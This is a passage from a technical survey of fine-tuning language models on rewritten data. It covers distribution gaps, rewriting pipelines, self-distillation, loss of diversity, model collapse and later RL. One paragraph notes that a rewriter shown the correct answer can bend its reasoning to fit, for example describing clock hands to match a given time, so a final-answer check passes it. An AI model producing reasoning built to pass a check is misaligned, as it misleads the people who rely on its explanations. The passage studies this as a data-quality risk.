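The phrase with "Check" has a total loss of 1.53 and a perplexity of 1.5. The phrase with "Probe" has a loss of 7.93 and a perplexity of 7.3, and the one unusual word accounts for 87% of that loss.

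The last column shows how strongly SFT raises each token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability. For a token with probability *p*, this push is 1 − *p*. "Probe" gets 56% of the total push in its phrase, which is less than its share of the loss. Most of the update therefore goes into a word choice that doesn't improve the advice. The model uses the same parameters for other prompts, so thousands of such updates can change its behaviour there too.

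Some papers make a stronger argument by treating SFT as off-policy learning, in which a model learns from actions that another policy chose. Estimating the SFT update from the model's own samples would require weighting each rare answer by the inverse of its probability, a factor of 1,000 for "Probe" alone. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn against applying this factor to ordinary SFT, which takes its answers directly from the dataset. In ordinary SFT, the push on a single token never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token is.

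### How rewriting changes the gap

Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of four kinds of text under the model they were about to train. The figures are medians, and the last column covers only two of the three tasks.

| Text | 3B model, three tasks | 7B model, three tasks | 3B model, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own wrong draft | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| The model's revision of that draft | 1.62 | 1.47 | – |
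| GPT-5.5's edit of the draft | – | – | 3.29 |
| GPT-5.5's own answer | 5.33 | 5.90 | 8.16 |

Both kinds of rewriting produce text that is further from the model than its own draft but closer than the expert's answer. A pipeline that starts from the model's drafts, as Constitutional AI does, will therefore usually move the data away from the model, and further if a stronger model does the rewriting. A pipeline that starts from human or expert answers can move the data closer. The wrong drafts have the lowest perplexity, so closeness to the model does not indicate quality.

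A model's rewrites can also differ more from its normal answers than they seem to. The model rewrites with a reference answer and an instruction in its prompt, and text that is likely given that prompt may be unlikely given the question alone. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to earlier rewriting methods, and log-probabilities from one of those methods support it.

### Solving the problem again with the reference in view

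That method comes from Shiwan Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Data Rewriting for Stable Off-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning*. (The study of judging and producing by Song, Zhang and colleagues has the same main title but is a separate work.) They started from about 48,000 mathematics problems with expert solutions and chose one training answer for each in up to three steps:

1. The model attempts the problem ten times. If any attempts are correct, the pipeline keeps one of them at random.
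2. If all ten fail, the model sees the expert's solution and tries ten more times, with instructions to solve the problem "in your own way, not by copying". The pipeline again keeps a random correct attempt.
3. If those fail too, the pipeline uses the expert's solution unchanged.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% of the answers came from the first step (rejection sampling), 24% from the second and 16% from the third. Rewrites make up under a quarter of the dataset.

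Replacing the expert's solutions with the model's unaided ones raised the average log-probability of an answer from −184 to −83. On the harder problems, where the model needed the reference, rewriting raised it only from −281 to −259. These log-probabilities are summed over whole answers, so they also depend on answer length. Still, most of the increase came from problems the model could already solve.

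The researchers also combined the new data with dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. In the basil example, this would reduce the loss on "Probe" from 6.91 to about 0.007, so the word would have almost no effect on training. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
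|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT on the new data | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning on expert solutions | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning on the new data | 42.0 | 24.1 |

SFT on expert solutions made Llama worse at the subject it was training on, while the new data made it better. But changing the loss helped both models more than changing the data did, and it needs no extra sampling, so a developer with expert answers has good reason to try it before building a rewriting pipeline.

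The researchers also tested the two kinds of replacement separately on Qwen, with dynamic fine-tuning. The unaided solutions alone added 2.2 points, the re-solved ones alone added 1.8, and both together added 5.4. More than two thirds of the 5.4-point gain came from two small sets of competition problems, so the apparent benefit of combining the two kinds of replacement may be partly luck.

### Training the rewriter to match the model

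Shiwan Zhao and colleagues tested their recipe only on mathematics. Wang and colleagues reproduced it alongside their own method, which trains the rewriter by RL, and also measured the effects on other subjects.

Their rewriter is the base model plus a small set of trainable weights. It sees a problem and the expert's solution and produces ten rewrites, each of which gets the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\left(1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}\right)$$

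The first term, $r_{\text{task}}$, is 1 if the final answer is correct and a judge finds the reasoning valid, and 0 otherwise, so a wrong rewrite gets no reward for good style. The second, $r_{\text{dist}}$, rewards a low value of $\ell$, the base model's average loss on the rewrite given only the question, as defined above. A rewrite gets 0.73 if its loss is one standard deviation below the average for the other correct rewrites of the same problem, and 0.27 if it is one standard deviation above. The third, $r_{\text{div}}$, rewards a rewrite that differs in meaning from the others, to discourage the rewriter from using one template for everything.

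The trained rewriter then produces one rewrite for each of 50,000 more problems. If a rewrite fails the check, the expert's solution replaces it. The general scores below come from exam-style questions, excluding mathematics.

| Training | Llama 1B, maths | Llama 1B, general | Llama 3B, maths | Llama 3B, general | Mistral 7B, maths | Mistral 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 27.3 | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
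| SFT on expert solutions | 15.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| SFT on rewrites from a fixed prompt | 13.8 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| SFT on data from the three-step recipe | 12.9 | 24.4 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| RL without SFT | 12.9 | 25.9 | 19.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 36.3 |
| SFT on rewrites from the trained rewriter | 15.1 | 25.9 | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

Every method caused some forgetting. Prompted rewriting and the three-step recipe reduced the loss of general skill but gave up part of the gain in mathematics. The trained rewriter kept most of that gain on the Llama models and exceeded it on Mistral, with a quarter to two fifths of the forgetting that expert solutions caused. However, it had the advantage of more data, since it learned to rewrite on a separate set of 50,000 problems that SFT on expert solutions did not use.

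The strongest evidence that the gap itself matters comes from removing parts of the reward for the 3B model. Without $r_{\text{dist}}$, the rewrites passed the correctness check just as often, and the mathematics score fell only from 21.1 to 20.7. But the general score fell from 43.2 to 39.4, slightly worse than plain prompted rewriting. The rewriter, the problems and the check were the same, so the loss must come from the style of the rewrites. Removing $r_{\text{div}}$ also lowered the general score, to 40.9.

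For the 3B model, training the rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, compared with 1.5 for producing the rewrites and 6 for SFT. A developer can train the rewriter once and reuse it on several datasets for the same base model. A rewriter trained only on mathematics also worked on medical exam questions. The model fine-tuned on its rewrites scored 63.9, compared with 64.8 after SFT on the original answers, and its general score fell by 4% instead of 21%.

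### Tasks the model cannot yet do

These mathematics models could already solve some of the problems. ReDraft addresses the harder case of a cold start on a task where nearly every draft fails. Besides counting, Zhang and colleagues used two such tasks: reading the time from a picture of a clock, and restoring the order of four shuffled pieces of a photograph. The model answers each question once. If the answer is wrong, the model sees GPT-5.5's answer and revises its own, and the pipeline keeps the revision only if it is correct.

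The 3B model read 0.03% of the clocks correctly, so rejection sampling would have produced almost no training data. With revision, 57% of the clock questions yielded an example. For the photographs, the share rose from 0.2% to 92%.

| Task and model | SFT on GPT-5.5's answers: gain | SFT: loss on older skills | ReDraft: gain | ReDraft: loss on older skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 3B | 10.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 | −0.5 |
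| Photographs, 3B | 68.8 | 2.6 | 77.5 | 1.1 |
| Clocks, 3B | 76.4 | 3.7 | 84.9 | 0.8 |
| Counting, 7B | 12.1 | 61.9 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Photographs, 7B | 70.3 | 7.3 | 71.6 | 2.0 |
| Clocks, 7B | 79.9 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 4.8 |
| Average | 52.9 | 16.6 | 56.9 | 1.5 |

The abstract reports 11.3 times less forgetting, but much of that comes from the 7B counting run. Without that run, SFT loses an average of 7.6 points and ReDraft loses 1.6, a ratio of about 4.6. The collapse happened again when the researchers trained the 7B model on all three tasks together. SFT on GPT-5.5's answers left it with a score of 31.6 on the older benchmarks, compared with 78.4 for ReDraft. ReDraft forgot less in every comparison, even where it trained for about twice as many steps.

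SFT on expert answers changed the weights by about 0.65% of their original size and ReDraft changed them by 0.56%, a gap too small to explain the difference in forgetting. The changes must also differ in kind, but the paper doesn't establish which ones cause the forgetting.

The small models could revise their drafts only because the instruction stated the correct answer. When given GPT-5.5's full response without the answer identified, the 3B model corrected 0.6% of its clock drafts and 2.5% of its photograph drafts. A 32B model corrected more than 96% on both. A developer with a small model can have the expert edit the drafts instead. With this method, the 3B model scored 85.8 on clocks, compared with 76.4 after SFT on expert answers, but the method reduced the loss of older skills by only 0.7 points. On photographs it reduced the loss by 2.1 points.

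### Learning from feedback without a stored dataset

A stored dataset of rewrites goes out of date during training. The rewrites are close to the outputs of the model that produced them, but every update moves the model away from that original version. Three methods from 2026 avoid this by having the model learn from feedback on new answers throughout training.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, propose a method called SDPO. The model answers a question, and the environment returns feedback *f*, such as an error message from running the model's code. The same model then processes its original answer again with *f* in the prompt, which changes the probability of each token. Training moves the ordinary probabilities towards these informed ones:

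$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

The update treats the second distribution as fixed so that the informed probabilities don't move towards the uninformed ones. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Adding this feedback to the prompt changes the model's probabilities mainly for the part of its code that sets the end of the range, so the update concentrates there. Nobody has to write a corrected answer, and the extra computation is one more pass over the existing text.

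*Self-Distillation Zero*, by He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), needs only a right-or-wrong verdict on each answer. In the first phase, which uses a stored dataset, the model drafts answers, then rephrases the correct ones and starts over on the incorrect ones. SFT on 6,000 successful revisions teaches the model to revise. In the next phase, the model answers 9,000 new questions, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the reviser, which is given the draft and the verdict.

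Song, Chen and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter model that drafts an answer, reads a critique from a 235-billion-parameter model, and rewrites the answer. Training then raises or lowers the probability that the model gives the rewrite as its first answer to the prompt alone. The weight on each rewrite is its score minus the average score of the first drafts. If the drafts average 0.25, a rewrite that scores 1 gets a weight of 0.75 and one that scores 0 gets −0.25. Subtracting the average score of the rewrites instead would give every rewrite a weight of zero whenever all of them succeeded, which is when the model has the most to learn from them.

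| Method and test | Before training | RL on scores alone | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, programming problems | 27.9 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Self-Distillation Zero, Qwen3-4B, eight maths and code tests | 49.8 | 53.1 | 60.3 |
| Text feedback, Llama 3.1 8B, logic puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 |
| Text feedback, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 |

SDPO reached the final accuracy of ordinary RL with a quarter as many generated answers. Self-Distillation Zero needed about as many generated tokens as the RL run it was compared with, roughly 225 million. The text-feedback method needs more computation because each training example takes two answers and usually a critique from the large model. Some of its gain also comes from the large model's knowledge. Replacing the critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct gave clearly worse results.

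Hübotter and colleagues also tested something close to a stored dataset. They had the initial model answer with feedback in its prompt and used the successful answers for SFT. The trained model scored 42.7 on the programming problems, compared with 48.8 for SDPO. Its average on other tasks fell from 43.5 to 41.4, while SDPO's fell to 42.4. SDPO's advantage on the programming problems is substantial, but the difference in forgetting is only one point. The model had written both sets of answers itself, so neither was far from its own distribution.

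In their experiments, when the prompt for the informed model also contained the failed attempt, its new answers led to the same result from the environment as that attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out. Accuracy after training was 44.5 with the attempt and 48.3 without it. In any rewriting pipeline, therefore, including a draft can make the rewriter more likely to repeat the draft's mistake, even while it keeps the wording close to the model's.

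### When a stored dataset still makes sense

For a cold start, the evidence favours a stored dataset, at least for the first stage. Zhang and colleagues tested a method related to SDPO in which the model re-scores its own answer with the expert's answer in the prompt. On the shuffled photographs, the 3B model gained 2.4 points with this method and 77.5 with ReDraft. Averaged over all tasks, 70% more training steps raised the method's gain only from 19.3 to 23.4, compared with 56.9 for ReDraft. The researchers left out a clipping step that the method's designers recommend, so it might do better with that step included. But if almost every token of an answer depends on a mistake at the start, adjusting the tokens one at a time doesn't show the model a complete correct answer.

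The live methods also depend on a model that can use feedback. SDPO did worse than ordinary RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Self-Distillation Zero, the live phase on its own barely improved the model, while SFT on the 6,000 stored revisions gave Qwen 7.8 of its 10.5-point gain and a second model 9.2 of its 10.4-point gain. Training on those records, which contain the failed draft as well as the revision, made the models' answers much longer. The live phase then cut the length by about half and added the remaining points. It is therefore sensible to use stored rewrites until the model sometimes succeeds and can revise, and then switch to live feedback.

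A stored dataset has practical advantages too. People can read it before training, which matters if the answers concern medicine or safety. It also suits feedback that takes days to arrive, such as an expert's review, because live training would have to wait for that feedback.

### Changes in content

A rewrite can match the model's style closely and still change what the answer claims. The rewritten basil answer from earlier said that too much water "is probably damaging the roots". If another rewrite dropped "probably", it would still meet all four rubric items and its perplexity might fall, but it would state a guess as a fact.

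Wang and colleagues measured how often a single rewrite loses the correct content. Their rewriters had the expert's solution in the prompt, so they only had to preserve the answer and give valid reasons for it.

| Rewriter | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, share that failed the check | 47% | 34% | 31% |
| Trained rewriter, share that failed the check | 40% | 25% | 23% |

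These failure rates are high for a task in which the rewriter can see the solution. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the reasoning, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Rewarding style and variety also slightly reduced accuracy. When the 3B rewriter was rewarded only for correctness, its failure rate fell from 25% to 22%.

Even a rewrite that passes may have changed the argument. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model given the correct answer in its instructions can copy it and adjust the reasoning to fit. On a clock question, it might describe the hands in whatever positions match the given time, and a check of the final answer can't detect this.

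Training on rewrites may also make a model hedge less, for a similar reason. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes an analysis of self-distillation in which giving the teacher rich information suppressed the student's expressions of uncertainty. Performance improved on the kind of task used in training and got worse on others. A rewriter with the answer in its prompt may leave out words like "probably", and a model trained on its text may learn to sound equally sure without the answer.

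The stored datasets in this section contain answers that a model rewrote or re-solved only once, so they don't show whether such changes build up over rounds. In the translation experiment by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, ten rounds barely changed the human scores, but the original sentence probably helped preserve the meaning. An essay or a piece of advice has no source text, so a rewrite can more easily add a point the writer never made, like the moral in the college essay.

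Even small losses in each round would add up. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of altering each detail, independently of the others. After four rounds, the number used in Constitutional AI, a detail would have an 81% chance of being unchanged, and an answer with five details would have only a 36% chance of keeping them all. To measure the actual rate, a developer could list the facts, hedges and requests in each first draft, mark the ones that the critique asked to change, and count how many of the others remain after each round.

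## Measurements of lost diversity

A set of rewrites can be less varied than the originals even when each rewrite preserves the facts and passes every check, so developers have to measure variety across the whole set.

### Ways to measure variety

The simplest measure counts word sequences. For sequences of *n* words,

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

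Longer texts score lower because common phrases recur, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) divides the count by the number expected from random draws.

A second measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. With $v_i$ as the embedding of answer *i*, the average distance among *K* answers is

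$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\big)$$

A third gives each text a score for some feature of style, such as its length, and takes the variance of the scores. The fourth is the entropy of the answers to one prompt:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain answer has none.

Suppose a model gives four short answers to the basil question, and a rubric requires a soil check and a step that could save the plant.

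| Draft | Score | Rewrite | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water it every morning. | 1/2 | Check the soil, then water it. | 2/2 |
| Move it into the shade. | 1/2 | Check the soil, then move it. | 2/2 |
| Repot it in fresh soil. | 1/2 | Check the soil, then repot it. | 2/2 |
| Buy a new plant. | 0/2 | Check the soil, then water it. | 2/2 |

Every answer improves, and every measure of variety falls. Simple word counts stand in for embeddings here.

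| Measure | Drafts | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Average distance between answers | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Variance of length in words | 0.25 | 0 |
| Entropy, if each row is equally likely | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |

The measures can give conflicting results. When Karouzos and colleagues compared a base model's stories with those of a fully trained version, the word-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used more varied words to tell more similar stories, so someone using only the word-sequence score would have wrongly concluded that the stories had become more diverse.

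RL needs variety among answers to the same prompt, but a cold-start dataset often has only one answer per prompt. To measure this variety, a developer has to rewrite several drafts for the same prompt and compare the results.

### Why shared criteria narrow a set

Let $Y_0$ be the draft and $Y_1$ the rewrite for a fixed prompt. Their joint entropy is the same whichever comes first in the sum:

$$H(Y_0) + H(Y_1 \mid Y_0) = H(Y_1) + H(Y_0 \mid Y_1)$$

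Rearranging gives the entropy of the rewrites:

$$H(Y_1) = H(Y_0) + H(Y_1 \mid Y_0) - H(Y_0 \mid Y_1)$$

The middle term on the right is the randomness that the rewriter adds. The last term is the uncertainty about which draft a rewrite came from. A deterministic rewriter always turns the same draft into the same rewrite, so it adds no randomness, and entropy can only stay the same or fall. It falls whenever two drafts become the same rewrite, as in the basil example, where it falls by half a bit.

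A rewriter that samples its text can raise entropy without adding useful variety. If it ignored the draft and picked one of eight wordings of "check the soil, then water it", entropy would rise from 2 bits to 3, but the number of different remedies would fall to one.

The rubric limits how far entropy can rise. Suppose *K* of *N* possible answers meet it, and a share *p* of the rewrites does. Then

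$$H(Y_1) \le h(p) + p\log_2 K + (1-p)\log_2(N-K)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. With 1,000 possible answers of which four meet the rubric, raising *p* from 10% to 90% lowers the ceiling from 9.6 bits to 3.3. If 40 answers met the rubric, the ceiling at 90% would be 6.2 bits. A theorem in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about RL: when few answers count as optimal, a rising reward forces probability to concentrate.

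Even a loose rubric leaves the rewriter's own habits. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model a writer's style as a probability distribution $p_i$ over features such as word choices. In the simplest case, each use of a shared assistant moves the style a fraction α of the way towards a common target *q*:

$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,p_i^t + \alpha\, q$$

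Subtracting one writer's equation from another's removes *q*, so the difference between the two writers is multiplied by 1 − α each round. At α = 0.3, 24% of the difference remains after four rounds. If each writer instead moves towards a separate target, the differences between writers approach the differences between their targets. The model describes people, but drafts that pass through one rewriter are in a similar position.

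### The homogenisation study

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) has the most extensive measurements of this pull. It uses 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 computer-science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote the texts, once when asked to rephrase them and once when asked to use the best syntax and grammar.

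The researchers scored each text's complexity by averaging five features. Four of these measure vocabulary, for example by the ratio of distinct words to total words, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. The researchers then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

| Model and request | Change in variance, abstracts | Change in variance, stories |
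|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper summarises the effect as a fall of 21% to 50%, which leaves out the smaller falls and the one increase. Ten of the twelve changes are significant by its main statistical test, the exceptions being the 16% fall and the increase.

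The researchers tried twelve requests with GPT-3.5 only, including opposites such as a more formal style and plain language. Variance fell under all twelve for the stories, by 18% to 45%, and for speeches from the US Congress, by 40% to 64%. For the abstracts, it fell under eleven, by 17% to 33%, and stayed the same when the request was for better fluency. For Facebook posts, it rose under four of the twelve. The paper's supplement describes the narrowing as holding for every request, but the results for abstracts and Facebook posts include exceptions.

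The rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, with 87% of similarity scores between the two above 0.95, but lost the author's voice. Classifiers that predicted authors' traits from the original texts were less accurate on the rewrites, and their errors were systematic. For example, they more often labeled members of Congress as older, male and Democratic. The rewrites also contained fewer pronouns and fewer words like "yeah" and "um". A dataset narrowed in this way would shift towards one voice rather than the average of its authors.

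Sourati and colleagues also examined about 778,000 stories, news articles and abstracts published from 2018 onwards. The variance in complexity fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. Rising AI use predicted later falls in variance for stories and abstracts but not for news. Trends over time can also have causes other than AI.

The homogenisation study measured rewritten human text, and nobody trained a model on the rewrites. Model drafts may have less variety to lose than human text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and model answers to the same questions, and the human answers scored 89 on a measure of lexical diversity while the model answers scored 80. On the other hand, the requests in the homogenisation study contained no rubric, and a rubric would have given the texts one more thing in common.

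### Whether the trained model narrows too

SFT could add to the narrowing, because it pulls probability towards the one stored answer for each prompt. *SED-SFT* (2026) attributes the sharp loss of variety after fine-tuning to this. It also notes that variety is unnecessary at many tokens, such as fixed conjunctions.

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family, through its published stages of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. One version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, and after SFT the average embedding distance of its answers was 62% below the base model's. Another version continued from that one with about 2.2 million examples from more sources, and after SFT its average distance was 38% below the base model's.

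This suggests that broader data preserve or restore variety, but the two datasets also differed in content and format. The advantage did not last through the rest of training, after which the first version retained 38% of the base model's diversity and the second retained 34%.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. Developers should therefore measure variety among acceptable answers, because a model can also produce varied answers by being wrong in many ways.

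Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers from the model itself, from four models of similar size, or from people, then measured the perplexity of its new answers under the untuned model. The untuned model's answers had a perplexity of 1.30. Training on its own answers lowered this to 1.26, while training on answers from four models raised it to 1.38 and training on human answers raised it to 2.68. The researchers interpreted the higher figures as a sign of a broader distribution.

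Perplexity under the old model measures drift as well as diversity, so a model that always gave the same unusual answer would score high. In the single-source condition, the source was the model itself, so the data was also closest to the model's policy. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of using several sources from the effect of using unfamiliar ones.

In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing rewriting. They prepared four kinds of SFT data for school mathematics problems, then ran the same RL on each resulting model. The first kind was the dataset's own solutions, the second came from rejection sampling, and the third was GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the solutions. For the fourth, they turned each solution into algebra, applied rules such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *ac*, checked the result with a program and had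 a model put it back into words. To score diversity, they sampled five answers to each problem after SFT and compared the reasoning steps.

| SFT data | Qwen 1.5B, diversity | Qwen 1.5B, accuracy after RL | Qwen 3B, diversity | Qwen 3B, accuracy after RL | Llama 8B, diversity | Llama 8B, accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 0.113 | 76.9 | 0.156 | 83.0 | 0.095 | 72.5 |
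| Rejection sampling | 0.082 | 74.4 | 0.109 | 80.7 | 0.062 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrases | 0.032 | 74.5 | 0.193 | 82.9 | 0.105 | 75.2 |
| Algebraic variants | 0.120 | 77.0 | 0.209 | 83.1 | 0.110 | 76.4 |

The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between diversity and accuracy after RL, and 0.67 on a second set of logic problems. These correlations are based on rankings of just four methods for each of three models, and the algebraic variants beat the original solutions by only 0.1 points on both Qwen models. Paraphrasing, which involved no critique or rubric, reduced diversity in the smallest model and raised it in the other two.

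The diversity score can be misleading. The highest score in the experiment, 0.50 for rejection sampling on the logic problems, came from a model that switched erratically between bare answers and long restatements of the question.

Other work connects the cold start to exploration, which in RL means trying varied answers. *ASTER* (2026) compared cold starts that taught different patterns of tool use, and the model taught to call tools most often kept the highest entropy throughout RL. *Fortune* (2025) warns that too many teacher examples can restrict a model to the teacher's way of answering, and leaves a systematic study of the trade-off to future work. None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewriting, which would require training some models on drafts and others on rewrites of the same drafts, then comparing the diversity of each model's answers.

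### Repeated training on model output

Losses of diversity can accumulate if a developer trains a model on rewrites, has that model write and rewrite the next dataset, and trains again. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

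Sampling alone is enough to cause it. A kind of answer with probability *q* is missing from *M* samples with probability

$$(1-q)^M$$

An answer that a model gives once in a thousand samples will be absent from a dataset of 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. If the next model learned its distribution from that dataset alone, it would never produce the answer. Similarly, Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the last one, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

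The theorem describes what happens over unlimited generations, but over a few generations sampling removes little diversity. Under perfect copying with *M* samples per generation, the chance that two random answers differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*M* each generation, so four generations with 1,000 samples each remove about 0.4% of it. In the basil example, a single pass of rewriting cut this chance from 75% to 62.5%. Over a few rounds of rewriting, the rewriter's preferences are a much greater threat to diversity than random sampling.

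Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then on text generated by each previous generation of the model. Performance on the original text declined when they kept none of the real data, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time. They generated text by searching for likely continuations, which itself favours common phrasing.

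Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the usual experiments are unrealistic because they discard earlier data. They trained small language models on children's stories, then either replaced those stories with model-generated ones or added the generated stories to the existing data. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because the error also rose when the replacement datasets were as large as the accumulated ones.

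In linear models, error provably grows without limit if each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, because every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulates instead, generation *i* adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, so the total is at most about 1.64 times the first generation's error. But a bounded error does not guarantee that all variety survives. Image models trained on accumulating face data preserved large differences such as gender but lost glasses and accessories.

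In repeated rounds of rewriting, accumulation would mean keeping human answers or unrewritten drafts in every later dataset. Keeping every revision, as Constitutional AI did, does not meet this condition if the drafts are missing.

The other reply is to check the data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found in experiments on matrix calculations and news summaries that even imperfect verifiers can prevent collapse. In the theoretical analysis in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), the benefit depends on the verifier's bias, how selective it is, and the number of samples. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), performance on mathematics rose and then fell when each round used the same amount of data, even though a reward model filtered the data. Increasing the amount from round to round worked better.

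In a rewriting pipeline, the acceptance test is the verifier. It can keep errors from building up, but it does not protect variety, because it would accept all four basil rewrites.

Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" because it mostly affects loops in which one model trains on its own unfiltered output. That is fair for a single cold start, which is only one generation, but less reassuring for a pipeline that repeats the process using the same model in every role and no outside check.

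### Remedies and their evidence

**Varied principles.** The model of Thejaswi and colleagues supports Bai and colleagues' untested expectation that random principles make revisions more varied, but the effect depends on how often a principle is drawn. If each answer moves halfway towards a principle in each of four rounds, keeping one principle per answer passes 88% of the variance between principles on to the answers. Drawing a new one every round passes on only 33%, because the draws partly cancel out. A developer who wants variety should therefore draw one principle per answer and keep it for all rounds.

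Karouzos and colleagues recommend using several teachers, and the results of Schaffelder and Gatt are consistent with that advice. Both studies concern models that write answers from scratch rather than revise existing ones. Text from other models is also less familiar to the model in training, so using several rewriters may increase both variety and drift.

In five of six comparisons in the homogenisation study, asking for better grammar reduced variance less than asking for a rephrase. This modestly supports light editing, though even the grammar request usually reduced variance. Small edits can also leave awkward joins in the text, as described earlier.

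Lambert lists **deduplication** among the standard defences, but none of the experiments above tests it on its own. Removing the repeated basil rewrite would raise the entropy of the set from 1.5 to 1.58 bits. Every answer would still start with "Check the soil, then", and any remedy the rewriter had dropped would still be missing.

**A reward for variety.** Wang and colleagues gave their RL-trained rewriter one, but they did not report how varied the fine-tuned model's answers were.

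A higher sampling temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. According to a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, this does not restore the variety that training on synthetic data removes.

Mixing in unrewritten answers has the best experimental support, from Shumailov and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues, though only for repeated training and mostly with small models. These answers can bring back the faults that rewriting was meant to remove. Running the acceptance test on all answers first, and rewriting only those that fail, avoids much of this.

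## What happens in later reinforcement learning

The best measure of a cold start is the model that RL produces from it. A dataset can raise scores after SFT but make no difference after RL, if RL would have taught the same thing without it. Testing this requires running the same RL from different starting models. Three of the studies below do that, but none compares starting models that differ only in whether a model rewrote the cold-start data.

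### What RL keeps from its starting point

In theory, RL with a KL penalty ends in the same kind of distribution as the ideal rewriting target described earlier, with the reward *r* as the score and β again as the price of divergence. For a starting model $\pi_0$ and any two answers *a* and *b*, this gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

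If the two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the starting preference doesn't change. A model that learned from its cold start to open basil advice with "You can" four times as often as with "First" would keep that ratio. If the rewards differ, the last term can easily outweigh the starting preference. Suppose a model initially refuses a request 99% of the time, and RL gives one point more for complying. With β = 0.1, the odds of complying grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the model ends up complying more than 99% of the time.

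Real training keeps the model less close to its starting point than the formula implies. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the model moved in each stretch but not in total. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real network RL on one task can change behavior that no reward measures.

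### DeepSeek's rewritten reasoning

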